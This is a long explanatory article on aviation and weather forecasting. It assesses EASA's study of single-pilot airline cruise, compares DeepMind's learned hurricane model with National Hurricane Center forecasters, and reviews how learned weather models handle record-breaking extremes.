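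*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines what would change in about 25 situations, from a call to air traffic control to a fire, if one pilot were away from the controls. It draws on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, one in an A320 and one in an A350, in which one pilot flew alone for up to 150 minutes. European rules already let a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully, so longer periods with one pilot at the controls would extend an existing practice.

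The sleeping pilot is the backup, and people think poorly just after waking. This grogginess, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen could act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask.

The A320 experiment showed no effect of sleep inertia on performance, as crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But few crews took part, and the woken pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test did not cover the most dangerous moments. Crews also found it difficult to work together again after the interruption. In the A350 experiment, most participants struggled to keep to the fixed recovery period, and they thought it especially unrealistic for a captain to sit out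 an emergency.

The pilot who stays awake may be the more serious problem. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable, but they were bored, and 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue during this part of the flight. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Workload could become high when the researchers simulated a complex failure, though it varied a lot between crews. In a medical emergency, pilots who called their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited.

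A colleague in the next seat is also the main way of noticing that a pilot is ill. In an older simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues argue that any detector would have to do at least as well. A camera can track eyelids to detect drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light may defeat it. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that covers every kind of incapacitation. Watching for odd commands works poorly in cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for a long time. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but would often be too late, and many cargo flights carry no attendants.

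Total collapse is rare, but milder trouble seems to be much more common. In the survey, pilots reported noticing a subtly incapacitated colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The questionnaire did not define the term, and Rutten and colleagues assume in their single-pilot report that the answers include colleagues who were merely exhausted. They also cite US data from the 1980s. On charter and similar flights, pilots became incapacitated in 32 cases, with 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. On scheduled airline flights there were 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. This is good evidence that a second pilot saves lives after a collapse, but it exaggerates the contrast if lone pilots who recovered and landed are missing from the accident data.

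Two pilots also catch each other's mistakes. In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected the choice only after the other pilot came back and they reviewed the options together. One error in a small experiment isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows the kind of mistake a second pilot can catch and a computer might miss. A computer can check predictable entries, such as a landing speed, much more easily than whether an airport is a sensible choice for a particular patient in particular weather.

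Even toilet breaks are an obstacle, because the pilot flying would have to stay belted in. Healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between breaks, which is less than the 150 minutes of the experiment. A pilot who could not wait would have to hand over to someone who had just woken up.

### "Not demonstrated" is not "shown to be unsafe"

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two. It did not conclude that flying this way is dangerous, and the study could not have shown that. The newest generation of airliners has about one fatal accident in 25 million flights, so a few dozen simulator sessions would give much the same results whether a lone pilot in cruise doubled that rate or left it unchanged.

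The study also did not assess the cockpit that manufacturers say they want to build. Manufacturers told Rutten and colleagues that new aircraft would monitor the pilot and help with failures, but didn't explain how these systems would work, so the researchers had to judge the promised safeguards without knowing how good they were. Manufacturers can't yet claim that their design would pass where the present one fails, though a future design might.

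The researchers identified particular jobs that a second pilot does now, such as checking decisions and noticing illness, and found no adequate substitute for them. That is a good reason to expect more risk with fewer pilots, even though nobody has measured how much. Manufacturers bear the burden of proof, because EASA allows such a change only if it is at least as safe as what it replaces.

Flying with one pilot for the whole journey would require much more capable automation. If the pilot collapsed near the ground, the system would have to detect it almost instantly and then complete or abandon the take-off or landing. Garmin Autoland already lands light aircraft in an emergency, but an airliner would need that ability in far more situations. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself. The pilot would then monitor it for hours and be useful mainly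 for unforeseen decisions that arise without warning.

A second pilot on the ground could help if the radio link were secure and reliable enough. Assigning a ground pilot to each flight would save an airline little, since each flight would still need two pilots. Having one person cover several flights would save more, but that person would face the same mixture of boredom and sudden work as the pilot in the air.

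### Airbus, the unions and the regulators

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine single-pilot airline flights, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus expected some of its aircraft to have the necessary technology by 2025, and worked with Cathay Pacific on long flights with smaller crews. Supporters point out that little happens while a plane is cruising, that airlines are short of pilots, and that crews have been shrinking for decades. An airliner in the 1950s might have carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator.

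That history is a fair argument that machines can take over skilled jobs in the cockpit without making flying more dangerous. It is weaker support for going from two pilots to one, because two pilots remained to check each other after the navigator and the engineer left, and a single pilot would have no other pilot on board to do that.

Airbus acknowledged much of this in the plan it presented in 2022. The plan aimed to manage drowsiness and incapacitation, reduce workload, limit errors and allow a safe toilet break, while preserving the pilot's role. Airbus has a commercial interest, since an aircraft that needs fewer pilots would be easier to sell. The savings for airlines are less certain. Rutten and colleagues did not expect an economic benefit, assuming that regulators leave the limits on pilots' working hours unchanged.

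Letting pilots sleep more could also make flying safer. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8 per cent of 7,200 respondents had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The survey was for the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. If the figure is even roughly right, the two pilots in a cockpit are not always both alert. But it also makes leaving one of them alone for two and a half hours harder to justify. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether the proposed rest periods would leave crews less tired overall.

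Pilot unions oppose the change. Their members' jobs depend on the outcome, but their objections are specific enough to judge on their merits. The German union Vereinigung Cockpit, in Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, argues that a lone pilot has far more to do in a crisis, that no system can yet make up for losing that pilot, and that delays and security weaknesses in radio links rule out a substitute on the ground. The EASA study broadly supports the first two points and treats the third as an unsolved problem. The unions did not overstate the study's result. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, a pilots' federation called it "not a final verdict".

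*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists both manufacturers (Airbus, Dassault and Embraer) and international pilots' associations among those the researchers consulted. The subject became so sensitive that EASA asked the researchers to stop updating the project's website and kept the project out of public conferences. That limited outside scrutiny while the work was under way, although EASA has since published the reports.

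By late 2026, regulators were not moving towards smaller airline crews. EASA was concentrating on better technology for two-pilot cockpits and was also working towards requirements for AI, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects projects such as Airbus's DragonFly, which tested automatic diversions and landings, to remain in research for the coming years.

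In the United States, the FAA has tightened the rules for some much smaller aircraft. It ended a 40-year exemption that let one pilot fly older Cessna Citation business jets, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The affected models were certified for two-pilot crews and have needed two pilots since 29 September (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*).

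EASA has not ruled out smaller crews, but it wants manufacturers to prove a "smart cockpit" in normal two-pilot flying first. Those flights should be a good test of a drowsiness detector, because the second pilot can report when it misses something or raises a false alarm. They will be less informative about whether one pilot can cope with a failure alone, because a colleague will always be there to help.

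## Do machines forecast the weather better than human forecasters?

Most claims that AI has become better at forecasting the weather are based on comparisons between learned models and physics-based ones. Comparing a model with human forecasters is different, because forecasters consult several models first, and their forecast may be better or worse than the best of those models. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes scores for both comparisons. In 2025 a learned model beat the physics-based models by a wide margin, but it beat the forecasters by less, and not in every part of the job.

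### Learned models against physics-based models

For everyday weather, machine-learning models quickly caught up with physics-based ones. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their model GraphCast with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many meteorologists considered the best in the world. GraphCast was more accurate on about 90 per cent of the 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for) that they tested.

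Machines took longer to forecast hurricanes well. Large-scale winds steer a storm, and a coarse model can represent them well, but a storm's strength depends on what happens near its core. Forecasters therefore relied on global models for track and on separate, finely detailed models for intensity. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes one learned model that predicts both. The model trained on almost 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The storm records matter because coarse weather data understate a hurricane's peak winds. ECMWF's learned model, which trained without them, forecast tracks well in 2025 but had no skill at forecasting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

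DeepMind and its collaborators published the model's results in *Nature* in August 2026. In a test on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model works on a grid of about 28 kilometres, far coarser than meteorologists thought necessary for forecasting intensity, and its developers don't fully understand why it does so well.

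Live forecasts are better evidence than a test on past storms, because nobody can adjust a model to suit storms that haven't happened yet. The NHC's annual *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for the 2025 Atlantic season. DeepMind's model misplaced the storm's centre by an average of 66.5 nautical miles (123 km) three days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model had almost the same error, 65.2 nautical miles (121 km), only two days ahead. This comparison therefore supports the "extra day" claim.

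The gain over the official forecast was much smaller. The official error was 62.2 nautical miles at two and a half days, so DeepMind's model was only about nine hours ahead of the forecasters. These conversions are rough because fewer storms last long enough to count at three days than at two. But the forecasters had clearly closed most of the gap, and they had DeepMind's model to help them.

### What forecasters added before learned models

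Long before machine-learning models arrived, researchers were asking whether forecasters improve on computer output. Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass (2005), in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics*, compared a year of forecasters' predictions for 29 places in the United States with statistically corrected physics-based models. The predictions covered daily high and low temperatures and the chance of rain. A simple average of several corrected models matched or beat the forecasters at nearly every location. The forecasters did best on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal.

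An average is a difficult opponent because errors partly cancel. If two forecasts each have a typical error of s, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

typical error of the average = s × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

If two models' temperature forecasts each have a typical error of 2°C and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has a typical error of about 1.4°C. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is about 1.7°C. If both forecasts always make the same error, averaging them doesn't reduce it. A forecaster who reads both models can get the same benefit by splitting the difference, so they need to know something more to beat the average.

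*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (David Novak and colleagues, 2014) examined many years of forecasts from the US office that issues national rain and temperature forecasts. For heavy rain a day ahead (at least an inch in 24 hours), forecasters improved on two American models by 20 to 40 per cent and on ECMWF's model by 5 to 15 per cent. They also improved on corrected temperature guidance, generally by a large margin when they changed it by 8°F or more. But they did not beat the best ensemble guidance after it had been statistically corrected and adjusted for local detail.

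Before learned models, human forecasters could beat a single raw model, but a well-corrected combination of models was already about as good as they were, or better.

### The hurricane scores for 2025

The NHC forecasts a storm's track and intensity for eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, its staff compare each forecast with the "best track", their careful reconstruction of what the storm did. They compare models and forecasters only on occasions when all of them made a forecast, so that a missing forecast for a difficult storm doesn't improve any score. They also use only model results that were ready in time for the forecaster to use. The 12:00 run of the main US global model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), is not ready until about an hour after the NHC issues its 12:00 forecast, so the NHC takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position.

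A raw error says little about skill unless we know how difficult the storms were. The NHC therefore compares errors with those of a very simple method that uses only the storm's recent movement and the habits of past storms, and has no information about the current atmosphere. The skill score is the percentage by which a forecast improves on this baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

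In the Atlantic, 48 hours ahead, the baseline error was 191.0 nautical miles. The official forecast had an error of 49.2 and DeepMind's model 41.4:

official skill = 100 × (191.0 − 49.2) ÷ 191.0 = 74.2%

DeepMind skill = 100 × (191.0 − 41.4) ÷ 191.0 = 78.3%

DeepMind's error in nautical miles was 16 per cent lower than the NHC's. The gap in skill scores is only four points because both forecasts are so much better than the baseline. Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the NHC from 12 to 72 hours. That fairly describes the skill scores but understates a 15 to 18 per cent reduction in error from 24 hours onwards.

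These are the average track errors in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the model had a clear advantage over the forecasters up to three days ahead, but it had none by day five. In the eastern Pacific, the two were equally accurate for the first day, after which the model did better, with an error 27 per cent lower at 96 hours. The forecasters still set accuracy records there that year for track forecasts at every range from 24 to 120 hours, although the storms were somewhat easier to forecast than usual.

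In the NHC's report, DeepMind's model had a lower track error than the official forecast in 13 of 16 comparisons, which cover eight lead times in each of two oceans. These results are hard to reconcile with the National Weather Service interview in which the NHC's Wallace Hogsett described the official forecast as "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast".

Hogsett's claim is easier to defend over a longer period. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the best individual model in the comparison, ECMWF's physics-based one, had about 5 per cent less track skill than the official forecast at most lead times. But the comparison didn't include DeepMind's model, which the National Hurricane Center (NHC) only began using in 2025. The *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* accurately states that "a few experimental models did have lower error than NHC at some forecast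 periods". The interview would also have been accurate if it had included this exception.

The official forecast did better against HCCA, the NHC's own blend of models, which weights models by their past performance and corrects their biases. This makes HCCA the closest hurricane equivalent to the averages that had matched forecasters on temperature and rain. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official track forecast had a lower error than HCCA from 12 to 96 hours, though only slightly lower for the first day. At 120 hours, HCCA had a lower error than both the official forecast and DeepMind's model.

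Forecasters may owe some of that success to DeepMind's model. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), the GFS had its largest five-day track errors in 20 years. Official forecasts usually do badly when the GFS does, but their track errors were below the five-year average. Local 10 thinks this was probably because forecasters could use DeepMind's model instead. If so, part of the forecasters' skill was in choosing to trust that model in its first season, when it had almost no record of live forecasts.

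### Storm strength and rapid intensification

People did better on intensity. These are the average errors in maximum wind speed, in knots (one knot is 1.15 miles per hour):

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
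| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model beat the official intensity forecast only at 36, 48 and 60 hours, so reports that it "topped" the official forecast are true only for those lead times in that ocean. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better than DeepMind's model at every lead time, though one of the US government's regional hurricane models beat both at four and five days.

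The forecasters' advantage at 12 hours appears in both oceans, and may come from having more detailed and recent information about the storm. DeepMind's model starts from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere, on a grid too coarse to show the structure of a storm's core. Forecasters can look at satellite images and measurements from aircraft flying through the storm, so they may see that the eye has just cleared, or that dry air is entering one side, before the model's starting data reflect it.

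The intensity of Atlantic storms was hard for both people and models to forecast in 2025, mainly because so many storms strengthened suddenly. Official errors were 40 to 50 per cent above the five-year average for forecasts 60 hours or more ahead. But the errors of the simple baseline rose even more, by as much as 90 per cent, so the forecasters' skill, which is measured against that baseline, stayed close to its highest ever level.

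Rapid intensification is a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum wind in 24 hours. Forecasts of it are the most important to get right, because people may go to bed expecting a modest hurricane and wake up to a devastating one. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025, and they made up about a tenth of all the forecasts.

Average error is a poor measure of how well anyone predicts such events. The NHC also uses the critical success index:

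critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose storms intensify rapidly 20 times. A forecaster predicts 8 of those, misses 12 and raises 4 false alarms. The index is 8 ÷ (8 + 12 + 4), or 0.33. A forecaster who never predicts rapid intensification scores zero, even though they are right on most days.

Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecast correctly predicted more episodes of rapid storm intensification than the model guidance did, and had a higher index, in both oceans. This is the best evidence in the NHC's report that forecasters add something to their models. Most of it comes from before DeepMind's model was available, so it doesn't show whether forecasters would still outperform that model.

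The scores in the tables also use the average of DeepMind's ensemble, and averaging hides sudden changes. If 10 of 50 ensemble members show a storm strengthening by 40 knots in a day and the other 40 show it strengthening by 10, the average rises by 16 knots, well short of rapid intensification. The full ensemble is more useful because it shows a 20 per cent chance of rapid intensification. Local 10 reports that, in an analysis of these probabilities for 2025, DeepMind's ensemble was the best available system two to three days ahead but performed poorly at shorter range. The forecasters' advantage is roughly the reverse, so the model is useful to them even where its average is no better than their own forecast.

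Hurricane Melissa shows how human forecasters and models can work together. A week before it struck Jamaica, the models disagreed about its path. DeepMind's model correctly predicted both the path and a Category 5 storm, the strongest class, according to KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends, the future of forecasting is AI* (2025). The GFS wrongly predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching the island. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that the NHC forecast Category 5 strength when Melissa had only just become a hurricane, and that it had never before done so for a storm at that stage. Its forecasters said DeepMind's model had made them more confident. Melissa came ashore on 28 October with winds of 185 miles per hour.

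Both Hogsett and a DeepMind representative warned against judging the model on Melissa alone. They were right, because the same season had several failures. Official forecasts had large intensity errors while Humberto was strengthening rapidly, and they wrongly predicted that Jerry would strengthen. In the eastern Pacific, forecasters underestimated how quickly Erick would intensify before it hit southern Mexico.

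### A steady forecast or an accurate one

The NHC also tries not to change its forecast too sharply from one six-hourly update to the next. People will soon stop listening to an emergency manager who orders an evacuation, cancels it and orders it again in a single day. Forecasters therefore wait to see whether a shift in the models lasts before they adopt it fully.

Suppose the last official forecast had a storm passing 120 miles west of an island, and a new model run has it passing only 60 miles west. A forecaster who moves halfway issues a track 90 miles west. If the next run returns to 120, the public has seen the forecast shift by 30 miles instead of 60. If the model stays at 60 and is right, the official track was 30 miles too far west, and the island had less warning.

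In the three days before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, its expected track shifted far to the east, which put Kauai and Niihau at risk of a direct hit. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the forecasts from DeepMind's model jumped back and forth before settling on the eastward shift, while the National Hurricane Center moved its forecast steadily east. Lowell passed close to the two islands without making landfall.

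Averaged over the storm, DeepMind's track errors were much lower than the NHC's. But James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who analysed the forecasts, judged that the official forecast settled on the track past Hawaii sooner and had better timing. The average includes every forecast for Lowell's long path across the Pacific, most of it over open water, while people in Kauai cared about one afternoon near the end. Getting that part right is more valuable, even if the season's table doesn't show it.

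Cangialosi and colleagues found that, from 2023 to 2025, the official track forecasts for four and five days ahead were more consistent than those from ECMWF's physics-based model, the GFS, the UK's model and the main blends. Their comparison did not include DeepMind's model, so Lowell is suggestive but cannot replace a season of scores.

Steadiness also may not need a person. A computer could apply the halfway rule to successive model runs, and the result would jump around less. It is harder to know when to drop the rule, such as when an aircraft has just found the storm's centre 40 miles from where everyone thought it was. Dan Brown, who heads the NHC's forecasting operations, makes a similar point in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). He says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists have to judge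 which of them best fits the current storm.

### How much the comparison can prove

The 2025 table contains fewer independent cases than its totals suggest. It covers 135 Atlantic forecasts at 48 hours and 59 at 120 hours, but these come from at most 11 storms, because DeepMind's model was not available for the first two of the season's 13. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to share errors. If the models are wrong about the wind steering a storm on Monday morning, they will probably still be wrong about it that afternoon.

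Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent cases such a series is worth, where r is the correlation between one error and the next:

effective number = number of forecasts × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

If r were 0.8, the 135 forecasts would carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. The 13 wins out of 16 on track are also weaker evidence than 13 wins in independent comparisons would be, because the lead times all draw on the same storms. One unusual storm can change a season's average considerably. Local 10 reported that Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic track errors by roughly 20 to 30 per cent at ranges of four to seven days.

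Comparing the NHC with the year's best model also relies on hindsight. The NHC's Atlantic track table includes about a dozen models and blends, and the one that finishes first in a particular year has usually had some luck as well as skill. The NHC would have done better in 2025 by copying DeepMind's track, but no one could have known that when the season began in June. The argument for copying it became much stronger once the same model led again the following year.

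Forecasters produce the official forecast after looking at DeepMind's model and everything else available, so it can't show how well they would do without the model. It can show whether their final changes made the forecast better or worse than the model alone. In 2025 those changes mostly made the track forecast worse on average, and mostly made the intensity forecast better. In a cleaner experiment, forecasters would write down a track before opening DeepMind's forecast and another one afterwards. Comparing the two would show how much the model helped and whether forecasters had moved far enough towards it.

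Forecasters may not find it natural to rely entirely on an AI model. Franklin told Freedman that DeepMind's model is "in some ways" a more difficult tool to use than the physics-based ones. Forecasters are used to examining the wind, pressure and sea temperature behind a model's prediction, and according to KIOS, Franklin thinks relying on AI without that information can be unsettling.

The people who scored the forecasts are not entirely independent either. Cangialosi and Martinez, who wrote the NHC report with two others, are co-authors of DeepMind's *Nature* paper, as are Hogsett and Franklin. But the NHC has an obvious interest in its own forecasters looking good, and its staff still published a table in which those forecasters often lose. The forecasts are also on public record, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

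### The 2026 season

By 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model had widened its lead in forecasting storm tracks, according to Franklin's figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, which Local 10 published. The model had lower track errors than the official forecast and all other publicly available guidance in the comparison, and its five-day error was as much as 30 per cent below the official one. Luck is a much less convincing explanation now that the model has led for a second season.

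The results for intensity were again different. DeepMind's model roughly matched the official forecast's accuracy, and HCCA was more accurate than both. HCCA's success may partly reflect DeepMind's, because the NHC added the company's model to some of its blends in 2026. Measuring what forecasters contribute will now require comparing them with blends that include the best learned model, a tougher standard than they faced in 2025.

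These scores depend heavily on Pacific storms. The Atlantic had no hurricane until Isaias on 7 October, the latest start since satellite records began in 1966, according to WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026). Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the season, while the eastern Pacific had ten (WFTV, *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records*, 2026). The September figures are provisional. The NHC published its 2025 scores at the end of March 2026, and if it keeps to that timetable, the final figures for 2026 will appear in spring 2027.

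Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle on 9 October. The Straits Times reports that DeepMind's model had indicated a possible tropical cyclone a week before the storm formed, and Brown said the AI models "performed quite well for track". In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, Lowry (2026) calls the forecast another huge win for DeepMind. Lowry also writes Local 10's hurricane coverage, so that coverage is not an independent source.

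Earlier warning of new storms could help forecasters. NHC specialists give each patch of disturbed weather a probability of becoming a tropical cyclone. In 2025 their Atlantic probabilities for the next two days were well calibrated on the whole, meaning that storms formed about as often as forecast. Over seven days, storms formed more often than forecast when the specialists gave a chance of 10 to 30 per cent. DeepMind now runs up to 1,000 scenarios for each storm, compared with 50 in 2025. This should give better estimates of unlikely outcomes, but there is little evidence yet on how well the larger set performs.

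### Tomorrow's temperature and rain

Evidence about everyday forecasts is older and less direct. The studies that compared forecasters with guidance on temperature and rain used physics-based models, and the developers of learned models have mostly compared them with other models, not people. Kate Musgrave, a Colorado State University hurricane researcher who studies the AI models and also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told KIOS that AI may be the future of forecasting everything from tornadoes to cold snaps, but this is an informed expectation and not a test result.

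Still, people probably don't do better than machines at routine forecasts. By 2014 forecasters could not beat the best corrected guidance on average, and learned models have since provided better forecasts to correct. An ordinary day also resembles thousands of days in the training data, and a forecaster responsible for hundreds of towns cannot study each of them as closely as the NHC studies a single hurricane.

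Older studies suggest that if forecasters still improve everyday forecasts, they do so in forecasts for the next few hours and on days when they have a strong reason to change the machine's forecast by a lot. A fair test would score those days separately, because a yearly average would mostly measure how often forecasters left a good forecast alone. The test would also count the changes that made the forecast worse.

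## Where do learned weather models fail?

A physics-based model can forecast weather that nobody has ever recorded, because its equations apply at 45°C as well as at 25°C. A learned model is trained only on past weather, usually about 40 years of reanalysis. If a town never passed 38°C in those years, it isn't obvious how the model could forecast 40°C there. Zhongwei Zhang, a statistician at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that learned models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

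If he is right, the models with the best average scores could be the least reliable on the days when a warning matters most. Those days are becoming more common because a warming climate breaks heat records more often.

### Record heat, cold and wind in 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on all land outside Antarctica. They used ERA5, the reanalysis that most learned models are trained on, and divided the land into cells about 28 kilometres across. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. Any 2020 value beyond those limits counted as a record, so an unusually mild January day could break a heat record.

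The test data included 162,751 record-breaking values for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. The heat records made up fewer than one in a thousand of the values tested, so a model could miss every one by several degrees and still have a good average score.

Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. The learned models usually had lower errors over all days, but HRES had lower errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days of the forecast and shrank beyond day five. The results were the same for the test year 2018.

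The learned models also underestimated temperatures during record heat and overestimated them during record cold, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. This pattern was much weaker in HRES. The learned models forecast too few records overall and tended to miss the same ones, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

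Someone who predicted a record every day would score very well on a test that looks only at days that turned out to be extreme. Statisticians call this flaw the forecaster's dilemma. To guard against it, Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms as well as misses, and ran a separate comparison using only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES did better both times. They concluded that the learned models have a "structural extrapolation problem".

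### Why an average forecast almost never shows a record

Two preprints from October 2026 dispute that conclusion: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). Both start from how the three models were trained. Each model issues a single number and was trained to minimize squared error. The number that minimizes it is the average of all possible outcomes.

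Suppose tomorrow will be either 35°C or 41°C, with equal chances. A forecast of 38°C is always wrong by 3, so its squared error is 9. A forecast of 41°C is right half the time and wrong by 6 the other half, for an average squared error of 18. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore favours a forecast of 38°C, even though that temperature won't occur.

The same thing happens with a more realistic spread of outcomes. Let the possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 39°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, in a place where the record is 40°C:

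chance of a record = chance of being more than (40 − 39) ÷ 1 = 1 standard deviation above the mean ≈ 16%

The single-number forecast is 39°C for every such day, so it never shows a record, even though about one in six of those days sets one. The forecast isn't faulty, but a warning service needs to know the chance of a record, which a single temperature doesn't give.

The apparent ceiling can have the same cause. On days that pass 40°C, the temperature averages about 40.5°C, so a forecast of 39°C is 1.5°C too low. On the rarer days that pass 41°C, it averages about 41.4°C, and the same forecast is 2.4°C too low. The error grows with the size of the record even though the forecast of the average is perfect. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this for any fixed forecast situation, but note that real data mix many situations, so the pattern there may be less tidy.

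This explains why the learned models forecast too few records and underestimated bigger records by more, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, not an average, so in the example it would forecast 40°C or more on about 16 per cent of days. But without extra information about the day, the record would be no more likely to fall on those days than on others. On the record days, HRES's forecasts would still average 39°C, just as far below the outcome. Its lower errors must come from something else, such as better information about the day, a tendency to forecast higher temperatures, or the data that Zhang and colleagues used to score it.

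### What ensembles did with record heat

A fairer test of a forecast is how much probability it gave to breaking the old record. With an ensemble, this can be estimated from the share of members that pass it.

Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. They used 2022 forecasts for all land areas, made 12 hours to five days ahead. They also tested a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, because weather services rarely issue raw model output.

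Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of new heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. On 19 July 2022, when the United Kingdom passed 40°C for the first time, London was hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles still gave a real chance of a temperature close to the one observed.

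Much of that gap comes from faults that forecasters already know how to correct. The raw physics-based members are too alike and too often too cool. After statistical correction, only 9 to 16 per cent of records exceeded every member, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. But the correction went too far and gave records too high a probability.

The Brier score penalises both mistakes. For each case it takes

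(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't. A 16 per cent forecast scores 0.71 when the record falls and 0.03 when it doesn't, and lower is better. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics-based ensemble's score for records by 24 per cent, while the corrected version improved on it by 14 per cent. WeatherNext 2's probabilities for records were also nearly right in total, so its advantage wasn't a matter of forecasting records too freely.

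Learned models look less accurate when checked against thermometer readings. At 5,778 weather stations, about half of the heat records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, so a forecaster who treated the hottest member as the worst case would have underestimated them. The physics-based ensemble did worse, with 62 to 63 per cent of records hotter than all its members.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on cold and wind as well as heat, again for 2022, with forecasts from two to ten days ahead. They scored the forecasts on both whether the weather would break a record and by how much. For heat records, the learned models improved on the physics-based ensemble by 18 to 34 per cent at two days ahead, but by only 2 to 10 per cent at ten. For cold records, the improvement was 34 to 41 per cent at two days and 9 to 17 per cent at ten.

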